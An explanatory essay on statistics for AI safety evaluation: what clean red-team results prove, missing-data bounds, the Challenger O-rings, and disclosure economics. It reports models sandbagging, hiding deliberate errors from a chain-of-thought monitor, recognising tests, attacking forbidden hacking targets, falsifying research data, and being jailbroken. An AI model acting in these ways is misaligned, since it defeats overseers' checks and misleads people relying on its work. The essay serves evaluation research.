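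Kaur turns a pass into a likelihood ratio by comparing a dangerous model with an acceptable one that has half the harm rate. The table combines some of Kaur's results, with the evidence converted to ratios.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Its chance of passing 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio for the acceptable model after a pass | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 10 | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 100 |
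|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A model that gives harmful answers to one in 100 prompts would give about five in a test of 520 prompts, so it would be surprising if it gave none. A model that does so for one in 10,000 prompts would give an average of 0.05 harmful answers in the same test, so it would nearly always give none. Finding no harmful answers is therefore strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one.

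The ratio a reviewer should ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. A reviewer who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, should ask for a ratio of 100. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to reach that ratio if dangerous models fail one time in 100, but not if they fail one time in 1,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum and concludes that, for the rarest harms, the field should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

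Rare harms matter because people send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). If one query in a million led to a harmful answer, a billion queries would produce 1,000 harmful answers.

### Why the hit rate alone is not enough

Skilled red-teamers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Call the chance that one run of a test produces a harmful result its hit rate. If *n* independent runs find nothing, Kaur's formula gives:

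likelihood ratio for the acceptable model = [(1 − hit rate on acceptable models) ÷ (1 − hit rate on dangerous models)]^n

Suppose a team would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team tries once and fails, that failure is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the dangerous model's harm rate were one in 1,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all with harmless responses, to give equally strong evidence.

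A second team also has a 90 percent hit rate on dangerous models, but it has an 85 percent hit rate on acceptable ones, perhaps because its grader marks any alarming answer as harmful. One failure by this team gives a ratio of 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5. Five independent failures give 7.6, which is still less than the first team's single failure. If both hit rates were 90 percent, the ratio would be 1 however many times the team tried. The attack success rate that developers often publish as a measure of red-teaming quality can't distinguish these two teams.

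A run here means a whole campaign. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has made one run, and a second run requires someone to start from scratch. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate run.

### Measuring the two hit rates

To measure the hit rate on dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts on such a model and succeeds in 18. The estimated hit rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. Assuming a 10 percent hit rate on acceptable models, one clean run could be anywhere from about 3 to 73 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

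According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the hit rate. Researchers can also make a positive control for concealment. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to scan code for security flaws and withhold the ones that are hard to find. Since the researchers know what the model is hiding, they can check whether a method recovers it. Such a control is useful only if it resembles the real danger. A model trained to hide flaws may be easier to expose than one that came to hide them in some other way.

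The hit rate on acceptable models is harder to measure because testers would need a model they already know is acceptable, and if they could reliably establish that, they would hardly need the test. They may still be able to put an upper limit on the rate, for example by checking how often the grader calls harmless answers harmful. If the hit rate on dangerous models is 90 percent, the ratio is 10 when the rate on acceptable models is zero and 5 when it is 50 percent. Testers who can show that the rate on acceptable models is no higher than 50 percent can therefore claim a ratio of at least 5.

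### Prompts that repeat each other or miss real use

Test writers often produce many prompts by varying one template, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

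Developers can also obscure how many answers were bad by counting prompts instead. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 test prompts led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card did not give the number of bad answers. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate what share of answers was harmful, which is the number that matters to users.

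Even a large set of unrelated prompts may not resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the queries came from ordinary users and the tests are supposed to imitate attackers. Comparing the tests with real attacks would be fairer, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

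A clean test sets no upper bound on the harm from kinds of request it left out. Ladkin and Littlewood raised the same underlying problem about operating histories. A model that refuses 520 plainly worded requests may have learned to recognise the wording. Attackers have got past models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or turning it into a role-play.

### Models that score below their ability

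A capability test finds nothing when the model fails, and models fail for many reasons besides inability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the detailed records of earlier tests. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. One scoring bug led testers to underestimate a model's performance by 16 percent. Graders also tend to score a refusal as a failure, even though the model may know the answer.

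Refusals greatly affected Astra's score on one of OpenAI's tests, a set of 60 questions about practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the expert benchmark of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, so the raw score could not have supported an inability argument.

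A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that a high score would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43 percent of the questions. After further training taught it to expect penalties for high scores, it underperformed on 96 percent. That training was designed to bring out hidden behaviour, so the 96 percent isn't a forecast for normal tests, but the 43 percent was measured before the training.

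It is less clear how often this happens in real evaluations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

Testers would like to catch sandbagging from a model's answers alone, as clinical psychologists do with people who fake memory loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 percent right, so someone who scores far below that must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform. The models mostly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always chose the first option would score about 25 percent whatever it knew, so the method would miss it.

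Another approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide underperformance but not that it does so unprompted.

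A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose the red team has hit rates of 90 percent on dangerous models and 10 percent on safe ones, but a dangerous model has an even chance of recognising the test and behaving well. The hit rate on dangerous models then falls to 45 percent, and the ratio for one clean run falls from 9 to 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6. Repeating the test can't fix this if a model recognises it either every time or never, because at least half of dangerous models would pass any number of runs and the ratio could never exceed 2.

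The positive control won't reveal the problem if the reference model shows its full ability when tested and the new model doesn't. A better control would be a model trained to hide its ability, such as the models trained to withhold security flaws.

### Where Kaur's calculation falls short

Kaur's sample sizes depend on how often a dangerous model would give a harmful answer, which nobody knows for most harms. Kaur took the rates from published estimates and admits these are sparse. The rate also depends on the grader, since a stricter one counts more answers as harmful. A developer therefore can't defend a test of 520 prompts by choosing the row of the table where 520 is enough. The upper bound of 0.57 percent doesn't need an assumed rate, though it still requires independent prompts and a grader that recognises harm.

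The results also depend on Kaur's choice to compare each dangerous model with one that is half as harmful. Kaur chose this comparison because safety reports often claim a 50 percent improvement, but a safety case may need to distinguish a dangerous model from a far better one. With a dangerous rate of one in 1,000, a ratio of 10 requires 4,602 clean prompts if the acceptable model is half as harmful, about 2,560 if it is a tenth as harmful, and about 23,000 if it is nine-tenths as harmful. Even a comparison with a perfect model would require about 2,300, so the conclusion about rare harms still holds.

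Kaur's most surprising claim is that, for a harm rate of one in 100 and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. But both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. A dangerous model should give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one about 2.6, so one is fewer than expected from either. Kaur mentions later in the paper that a single harmful answer can count in the model's favour. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean test could outweigh a discovered failure in an argument about whether the model is dangerous.

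The paper also claims that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model is *capable* of producing a harmful output, however many prompts the testers use. If this were true of all tests, inability arguments would be hopeless. It is true of a fixed list of prompts that would rarely draw out the ability, but not of the red team that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models, because Kaur's own formula gives that team's failure a ratio of 9. Kaur defines capability as producing the output under *any* method of elicitation, so a reviewer can reasonably worry that someone will find a better method next year. That is a reason to doubt the 90 percent hit rate, but the failure would still be informative.

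Finally, the calculation uses only a count of harmful answers, but a test can record more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a way to estimate the chance of a rare harmful answer to a given query with far fewer samples than simply repeating the query would need. These methods may help tests show more about rare harms, but a forecast fails if the pattern changes beyond the tested range or if the model behaves differently outside tests.

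### What recent system cards report

Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published with their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and none of the documents gave the information about clustering needed to interpret that result. OpenAI's September 2026 card for Astra reports such details better, and several of its results show how to interpret a test that found no harmful cases.

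In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. Sol serves as a positive control because its attacks show that the test can detect this behaviour. A model that behaved like Sol would have only about a 0.03 percent chance of making no attacks in ten independent attempts. The result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this situation, but the test could easily miss an attack rate of one in 1,000. OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on Astra's attack rate. OpenAI does warn that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

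A related test by the UK AI Security Institute supports that warning. The institute simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be, so the institute is unsure how Astra would behave with real ones.

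Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo did not treat even the larger test as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test.

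OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. None of Astra's flags were at the highest level of severity, so by the rule of three, the rate of such flags is below about one in 18,000 tasks. The rate of behaviour that severe could be higher if the monitor misses some of it.

Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. These results may be consistent, because the firms could have tested after the fixes or found only milder problems. But OpenAI's searchers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, so a reviewer should ask how many of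 these jailbreaks the outside firms would have found. The jailbreaks could have served as positive controls, known flaws used to check whether the firms' methods detect them.

Developers sometimes decide that a clean result isn't worth reporting. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had often shown that it recognised the scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real case.

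Capability tests have the opposite problem when models start to pass them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's system cards, criticizes the company's most demanding assessments for drifting from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because models keep reaching the top scores. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

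Anthropic has also become less confident in its ratings of alignment risk, the danger from a model's own misbehaviour. In July 2026, it rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 5, partly because the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with its predecessors. By September, it had raised the rating for its newest models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

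## Working out why data are missing and how much that could matter

The calculations for the delivery-robot fleet have used only the 80 depots that filed returns, but the company's claim covers all 100. How much the other 20 could change the answer depends on why they didn't file, and especially on whether depots where a robot had injured someone were less likely to file.

### Rubin's three categories

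In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three categories that statisticians still use. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues define them by what the chance of a value being missing depends on (*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, 2008).

Data are *missing completely at random* if their chance of being missing has nothing to do with the values people were trying to collect. Suppose all 100 depots filed, but a disk failed at head office and destroyed 20 of the returns. Depots with injuries were no more likely than others to have their returns on that disk, so the remaining 80 are a fair sample of the fleet.

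Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance that they are missing depends only on things that somebody recorded. Suppose busy downtown depots often skip their paperwork, and the company knows which depots are downtown. If a downtown depot with an injury is as likely to file as a downtown depot without one, the returns are missing at random. They are no longer a fair sample, but the company can correct for that.

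For example, imagine that all 60 suburban depots filed returns but only 20 of the 40 downtown depots did. Ten of the downtown returns and six of the suburban ones list a brake fault, which is 16 of 80 returns, or 20 percent. But the 20 downtown returns have to represent 40 depots, so the best estimate is that 20 downtown depots and 6 suburban ones had a fault, or 26 percent of all depots.

Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of being missing depends on the unseen value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. A manager whose robot has broken someone's wrist may put off filing a return because it will lead to awkward questions. The returns that arrive then show a lower injury rate than the fleet really has, and giving some of them more weight can't correct this, because the depots with injuries haven't filed.

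The same returns can belong to different categories for different questions. If injuries embarrass managers but brake faults don't, the returns might be good enough to estimate brake faults but useless for estimating injuries.

### Why the returns cannot settle the question

A reviewer can sometimes show that data are not missing completely at random. If all 20 silent depots turn out to be downtown, when only 40 of the 100 are, the odds against that happening by luck are more than a billion to one. It is much harder to tell whether the silence also depends on injuries. Consider two explanations of what the company received:

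- No depot had an injury, and each depot had an 80 percent chance of filing.
- Each depot had a 20 percent chance of an injury. Depots with injuries never filed, and the rest always did.

Under both explanations, each depot has an 80 percent chance of sending a clean return and a 20 percent chance of sending nothing. The likelihood ratio between the explanations is therefore exactly 1, and returns from more depots wouldn't help to choose between them, however many were collected. Yet none of the 20 silent depots had an injury under the first explanation, and all of them did under the second.

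Molenberghs and colleagues proved that any model in which the chance of being missing depends on the unseen values has a counterpart that assumes the data are missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well. The original fitted model has one part that describes the observed data and the pattern of gaps, and another that predicts the missing values. The counterpart keeps the first part and replaces the predictions with those that would hold if the data were missing at random, so the fit stays the same but the gaps are filled differently. Statisticians do sometimes test one kind of model against the other, but the result depends on assuming a particular form for the model, which the data can't confirm.

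Data can refute some stricter assumptions. Bojinov, Pillai and Rubin (2017), in *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data*, offer three tests of the assumption that the process behind the gaps would *always* produce data that are missing at random. Suppose the company's form has a box for injuries and a box for near misses, and depots sometimes leave one blank. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, depots that left the injury box blank should report about as many near misses as other depots of the same size. If they report many more, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and the reviewer knows to investigate the injury box.

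Passing such a test proves little. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes similar tests, which need at least two items with gaps, and says they can refute the assumption but never verify it. The tests also need a lot of data. In simulations by Bojinov and colleagues, the best of the three tests gave the right result 70 percent of the time with 100 records and 98 percent with 500. The tests can't help with the 20 depots that left every box blank.

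### Evidence from outside the returns

The most direct solution is to visit the silent depots. Auditors can visit only some of them if they choose those at random. The table shows, at 95 percent confidence, how many of the 20 could still have had an injury if auditors search each chosen depot thoroughly and find no injuries.

| Silent depots visited, with no injuries found | Most silent depots that could have had an injury |
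|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 |

Five random visits that find no injuries would make the worst possibilities unlikely. If nine of the silent depots had injuries, five visits would miss all nine only 3 percent of the time. But the auditors must stick to the depots they picked. If they replace a manager who refuses to see them with one who agrees, they will have a sample of cooperative managers, which was the original problem. They also need to check something more reliable than the manager's memory, such as repair logs or camera footage.

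A reviewer can also find out why each return is missing. Suppose the email logs show that 12 of the 20 depots tried to file on an evening when the company's server was down. The server would have failed whether or not those depots had injured anyone, so it is reasonable to treat them like the 80 that filed. It is less reasonable when the manager was too busy to file, because an injury may have kept the manager busy. A manager's decision not to file is a different problem, because it may itself be evidence of an injury.

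Outside records can show whether depots that sent no return were more likely to have injuries. Suppose an insurer has received injury claims against three depots, and all three are among the 20 that sent no return. If injuries had no connection with whether a depot sent a return, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The claims would also mean that at least three depots probably had injuries, whatever the returns show. Finding no claims would be less informative, because many injured people never make one.

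### Assuming that the silent depots are like the others

A reviewer who can't get more evidence has three common ways to treat the silent depots. They are easier to compare by the share of depots with at least one injury than by the total number of injuries, because a depot either had an injury or didn't, whereas the number of injuries at a silent depot has no obvious maximum. The comparison assumes for now that the 80 returns are correct.

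The simplest treatment assumes that the silent depots resemble the rest. The 80 returns are then like 80 independent trials without a failure, and the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of:

1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7 percent

This bounds the chance that a depot of this kind has an injury over a similar period, which is what the company needs to know about next year. The assumption leads to an even stronger conclusion about the past. If two of the 100 depots had injuries, and 20 returns went missing purely by luck, both depots would be among the missing ones only 3.8 percent of the time. The company could therefore be 95 percent confident that at most one depot had an injury. That is a strong conclusion to draw when 20 returns are missing, and it depends entirely on the assumption that they went missing by luck.

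This treatment is appropriate when somebody knows why the returns are missing and the reason can't depend on injuries, as with the failed disk. It may also be appropriate after a random follow-up has found nothing unusual. The reviewer should still compare the missing depots with similar depots that filed. If all the missing depots are downtown and only 20 downtown depots filed, the upper bound for a downtown depot is 14 percent.

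### Assuming nothing about them

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that avoids such assumptions by working out every answer the missing values would allow. These are called worst-case bounds. For the fleet:

share of all depots = 0.8 × share of filing depots + 0.2 × share of silent depots

None of the 80 depots that filed had an injury. Anywhere from none to all of the silent depots could have had one, so the share of all depots with an injury is between 0 and 20 percent. The width of this range equals the fraction of depots with missing data, so collecting more detail from the 80 that filed wouldn't narrow it.

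A reviewer might need to consider a figure higher than 20 percent, because 20 percent describes only these 100 depots in this period. If 20 of the 100 did have injuries, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of injuries at a similar depot in future would be about 28 percent.

The range also assumes that the 80 returns are accurate. If a depot with an injury had only a one-in-ten chance of recording it, the upper bound from the first treatment would rise from 3.7 to 37 percent. Without any assumption about recording, all 100 depots could have had injuries.

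Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, want to estimate how much more often AI systems cause harm when people give them more autonomy. They suggest using Manski's bounds with AI incident databases, which mostly capture highly visible events. The more incidents go unreported, the wider the range of estimates that fits the reported ones. Applying the bounds will be harder here than for the fleet, because the robot company has a list of its depots and can count those that didn't report. Nobody has a list of unreported AI incidents, so their share would be a guess.

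A common objection is that worst-case bounds are too wide to use. If 20 of a company's 100 depots didn't report, the company can't show that fewer than 20 percent had injuries, however well it runs the other 80. The company might say that no sensible person believes all 20 had injuries.

That may be true, but the bounds are wide because the returns contain no information about the depots that didn't report. They are not a prediction that someone was hurt at every one of those depots. Any narrower range requires an added assumption, which the company is free to make if it can defend it.

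Wide bounds can also be enough to make a decision. If the company only had to show that fewer than a quarter of its depots had injuries, it could do so without visiting any of them. If the limit were 5 percent, the missing returns would be worth chasing. Learning more about the depots that sent no return can narrow the range. For example, if storage records show that eight of them had no robots running all year, the upper end drops from 20 to 12 percent.

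The objection is fair when a reviewer treats the top of the range as the best estimate. Worst-case bounds are most useful as a first step, or when nobody knows why the data are missing and a mistake would cause serious harm.

### Asking what would change the decision

A tipping-point analysis finds how bad the missing data would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the company claims that fewer than 5 percent of its depots had an injury. If five of the 20 depots that did not report had injuries, the share would be exactly 5 percent and the claim would be false. The reviewer can then ask whether five or more is plausible, rather than consider every number from 0 to 20.

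If five of the 20 depots that did not file had injuries, that would be a quarter of them, compared with none of the 80 that filed. If those 20 had the same chance of an injury as the others, and that chance was as high as the 3.7 percent bound, five or more would have injuries less than once in 1,000 times. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce five, and the claim is at risk mainly if depots with injuries tended not to file. The claim is probably safe if the 20 returns were on a failed disk, but five becomes more plausible if managers lose a bonus when they report an injury.

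The analysis also shows how much follow-up the company needs. If five of the 20 silent depots had injuries, nine random visits would miss all five only 3 percent of the time, so nine visits that found no injuries would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than five did. A claim that fewer than 1 percent of depots had an injury would be much harder to defend, because an injury at a single silent depot could make it false. The auditors would have to visit at least 19 of the 20 to reach the same confidence.

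Tipping-point analysis works best when there is a definite limit and people disagree about the missing data. They don't have to agree on how many of the depots that didn't report had injuries, only on whether the number could reach five. The method doesn't estimate how probable that is, so it won't help if one side thinks five is absurd and the other thinks it is likely, and they will need to visit some of the depots instead.

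### The Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger involved several kinds of missing data. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built from stacked segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. On the night of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 31°F, just below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight gas had got past the first seal in two joints.

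Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off the next morning. It broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that on the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage but not those of flights without it. The table uses the Commission's figures for all the earlier flights.

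| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The last column shows that every cool flight had damage but only 15 percent of the warm ones did. Without that column, there is no obvious pattern, because four damaged flights were cool and three were warm, including one at 75°F. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3 percent of the time.

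Even this table may have a gap. *The Challenger disaster*, a statistical case study, lists only 23 of the 24 earlier flights, omitting the fourth, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The Commission seems to count that flight among its 17 undamaged ones, though one warm flight makes little difference to the pattern.

In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the introduction to a 1989 reanalysis by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The introduction explains that people left the undamaged flights off the plot because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. In Rubin's terms, dropping flights because they had no damage turned complete data into data missing not at random. Cherry also wonders whether the plot would have misled people if the 75°F flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two. The remaining points might then have suggested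 that cold was a problem, even without the undamaged flights.

*O-ring Failure Rates Prior to the Challenger Shuttle Loss*, a tutorial from the astrophysics institute KIPAC, fits the same model to more and less complete versions of the data to see what the missing flights contribute. In one version, the model includes the number of undamaged flights but assumes that their temperatures could lie anywhere in the plotted range. The estimated chance of damage at 60°F is then 32 percent, close to the average for all flights, so the effect of cold largely disappears. To see that effect, people needed to know both how many flights were undamaged and that those flights had all been warm.

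With the complete data, KIPAC estimates an 83 percent chance of some O-ring damage at 36°F, with a 68 percent interval from 58 to 96 percent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13 percent chance that an O-ring failure would destroy a shuttle launched at 31°F, and about a 2 percent chance at 60°F. These figures are much lower than the chance of damage because O-rings could be damaged without failing completely. All seven flights with damaged O-rings had returned safely.

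### The launches that nobody had made

The estimates for 31°F and 36°F are extrapolations, because no shuttle had flown with O-rings between 31°F and 53°F. Adding the undamaged flights back therefore couldn't show directly what would happen at those temperatures. There were no flight data at 31°F, so the worst-case bounds on the chance of damage there run from 0 to 100 percent.

The Commission went further than the data supported when it wrote that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. With damage on four flights out of four, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of damage was above 47 percent. To say anything about 31°F, a statistician also has to assume that the risk doesn't fall as the temperature drops.

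There were physical reasons to assume that, since rubber stiffens in the cold and a stiff O-ring is slow to fill a gap. Thiokol's engineers had tested this in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But Thiokol had also fired four boosters on the ground with O-rings between 47°F and 50°F, and the seals had held. The evidence from below 53°F was therefore mixed, and none of it came from near freezing.

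### Tufte's criticism and the engineers' reply

In his book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers. None of the 13 charts they had sent NASA plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, and the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights were missing. Tufte thought the engineers had the right theory but failed to display the evidence for it. With the correct plot, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

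Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's plot because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who had argued hardest against the launch. In September 1985, he had listed information that might explain the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but the engineers received none of it.

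They also accuse Tufte of plotting the wrong things. The engineers were worried about "blow-by", hot gas getting past a seal that hadn't closed in time, while Tufte's plot combined several kinds of damage into one score. Blow-by at 53°F left jet-black grease around large parts of two joints. At 75°F, it left a smaller, greyer patch. Tufte also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. On the flight where the O-rings were at 53°F, the air was at 64°F. Correcting this mistake wouldn't remove the pattern, because a flight at 64°F would still be one of the four coldest.

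In the reply, Robison and colleagues agree with Tufte that the charts gave temperatures for only two flights. If so, the incomplete plot, with its seven damaged flights, may be a later reconstruction, although Cherry's extract describes it as important to the discussion before the launch and *The Challenger disaster* attributes it to the engineers. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that during an argument about those two flights, someone pointed out that blow-by had also happened at 75°F. That comparison had the same flaw as the plot, since both flights had blow-by and nobody brought up the flights without it.

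Boisjoly had an obvious interest in defending the engineers, but Tufte's charge of incompetence seems unfair if they had asked for the data and not received it. NASA and Thiokol are harder to excuse. Robison and colleagues argue that calculating O-ring temperatures for every flight would have taken a lot of work, which didn't seem worthwhile when nobody thought temperature mattered. Yet a briefing in February 1985, based on Thiokol's own analysis, had concluded that low temperature made blow-by more likely. The two organisations then had eleven months to look up how cold the other launches had been, but the Commission found that neither did the analysis.

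Tufte was probably also too confident that a better plot would have stopped the launch. The engineers had already given the managers a clear recommendation, and the managers responded by asking for proof. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first recommended against launching and then changed his mind. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that night it felt it had to show the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Tufte's plot would have strengthened the case for waiting, but it would still have included no flights below 53°F. As long as the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail, the lack of launches in such cold favoured going ahead.

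## What to infer when a developer did not look

NASA and Thiokol had eleven months to look up how cold the earlier shuttle launches had been, and neither did. A disk failure destroys records regardless of what they contain. But a company that could easily have run a test and has no result to show made a choice, and that choice may have depended on what it knew or feared about its product.

### Why silence can give bad news away

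In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers may reveal everything they know about their products, even if no law requires it and most would rather keep quiet.

Suppose five companies each make a delivery robot, and the robots scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a braking test, where 5 is best. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or say nothing. It can't lie, because buyers can check the test certificate. Buyers know that every company has a score, and they pay more for a robot they believe is better.

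If no company publishes, buyers assume that every robot has the average score, 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 can do better than that, so they publish. Buyers now know that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

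Inferring bad results from a developer's silence works only if publishing has no downside, buyers can verify what they read, and they know that the evidence exists. Publishing safety evidence often does have a downside. For example, a full report on how testers got past a product's security would help attackers, so a developer can have a good reason not to publish it. That isn't a good reason to withhold it from a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential.

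### When the developer may have nothing to show

In 1985, accounting researcher Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that buyers know the evidence exists. A seller with bad results can then pass for one with no results. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* says such sellers can "pool" with those who received no information.

Suppose only half of the robot companies have run the braking test, and all five scores are equally likely. A silent company may have a 1 or a 2, or it may have no score, in which case buyers should expect its robot to be average. Buyers should therefore value a silent company's robot at about 2.6. A company with a 2 gains by keeping quiet, so the unravelling stops. If 90 percent of companies have run the test, the value of a silent company's robot falls to about 1.7, and the company with a 2 publishes its score.

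The same reasoning applies when a product is simply safe or unsafe. Imagine 100 products, of which 50 are unsafe. Companies use a perfectly accurate test, publish good results and hide bad ones. If they test 80 percent of products, whether or not the products are safe, they publish results for 40 safe ones. Of the 60 products without a published result, 50 are unsafe, so the lack of a published result raises the probability that a product is unsafe from 50 to 83 percent. If companies test only 20 percent of products, 90 have no published result, and the probability rises only to 56 percent.

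The general formula is:

P(unsafe | silence) = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the product is unsafe before accounting for the lack of a published result, and *t* is the share of safe products whose makers test them and publish the result. The likelihood ratio in favour of the product being unsafe is 1 ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

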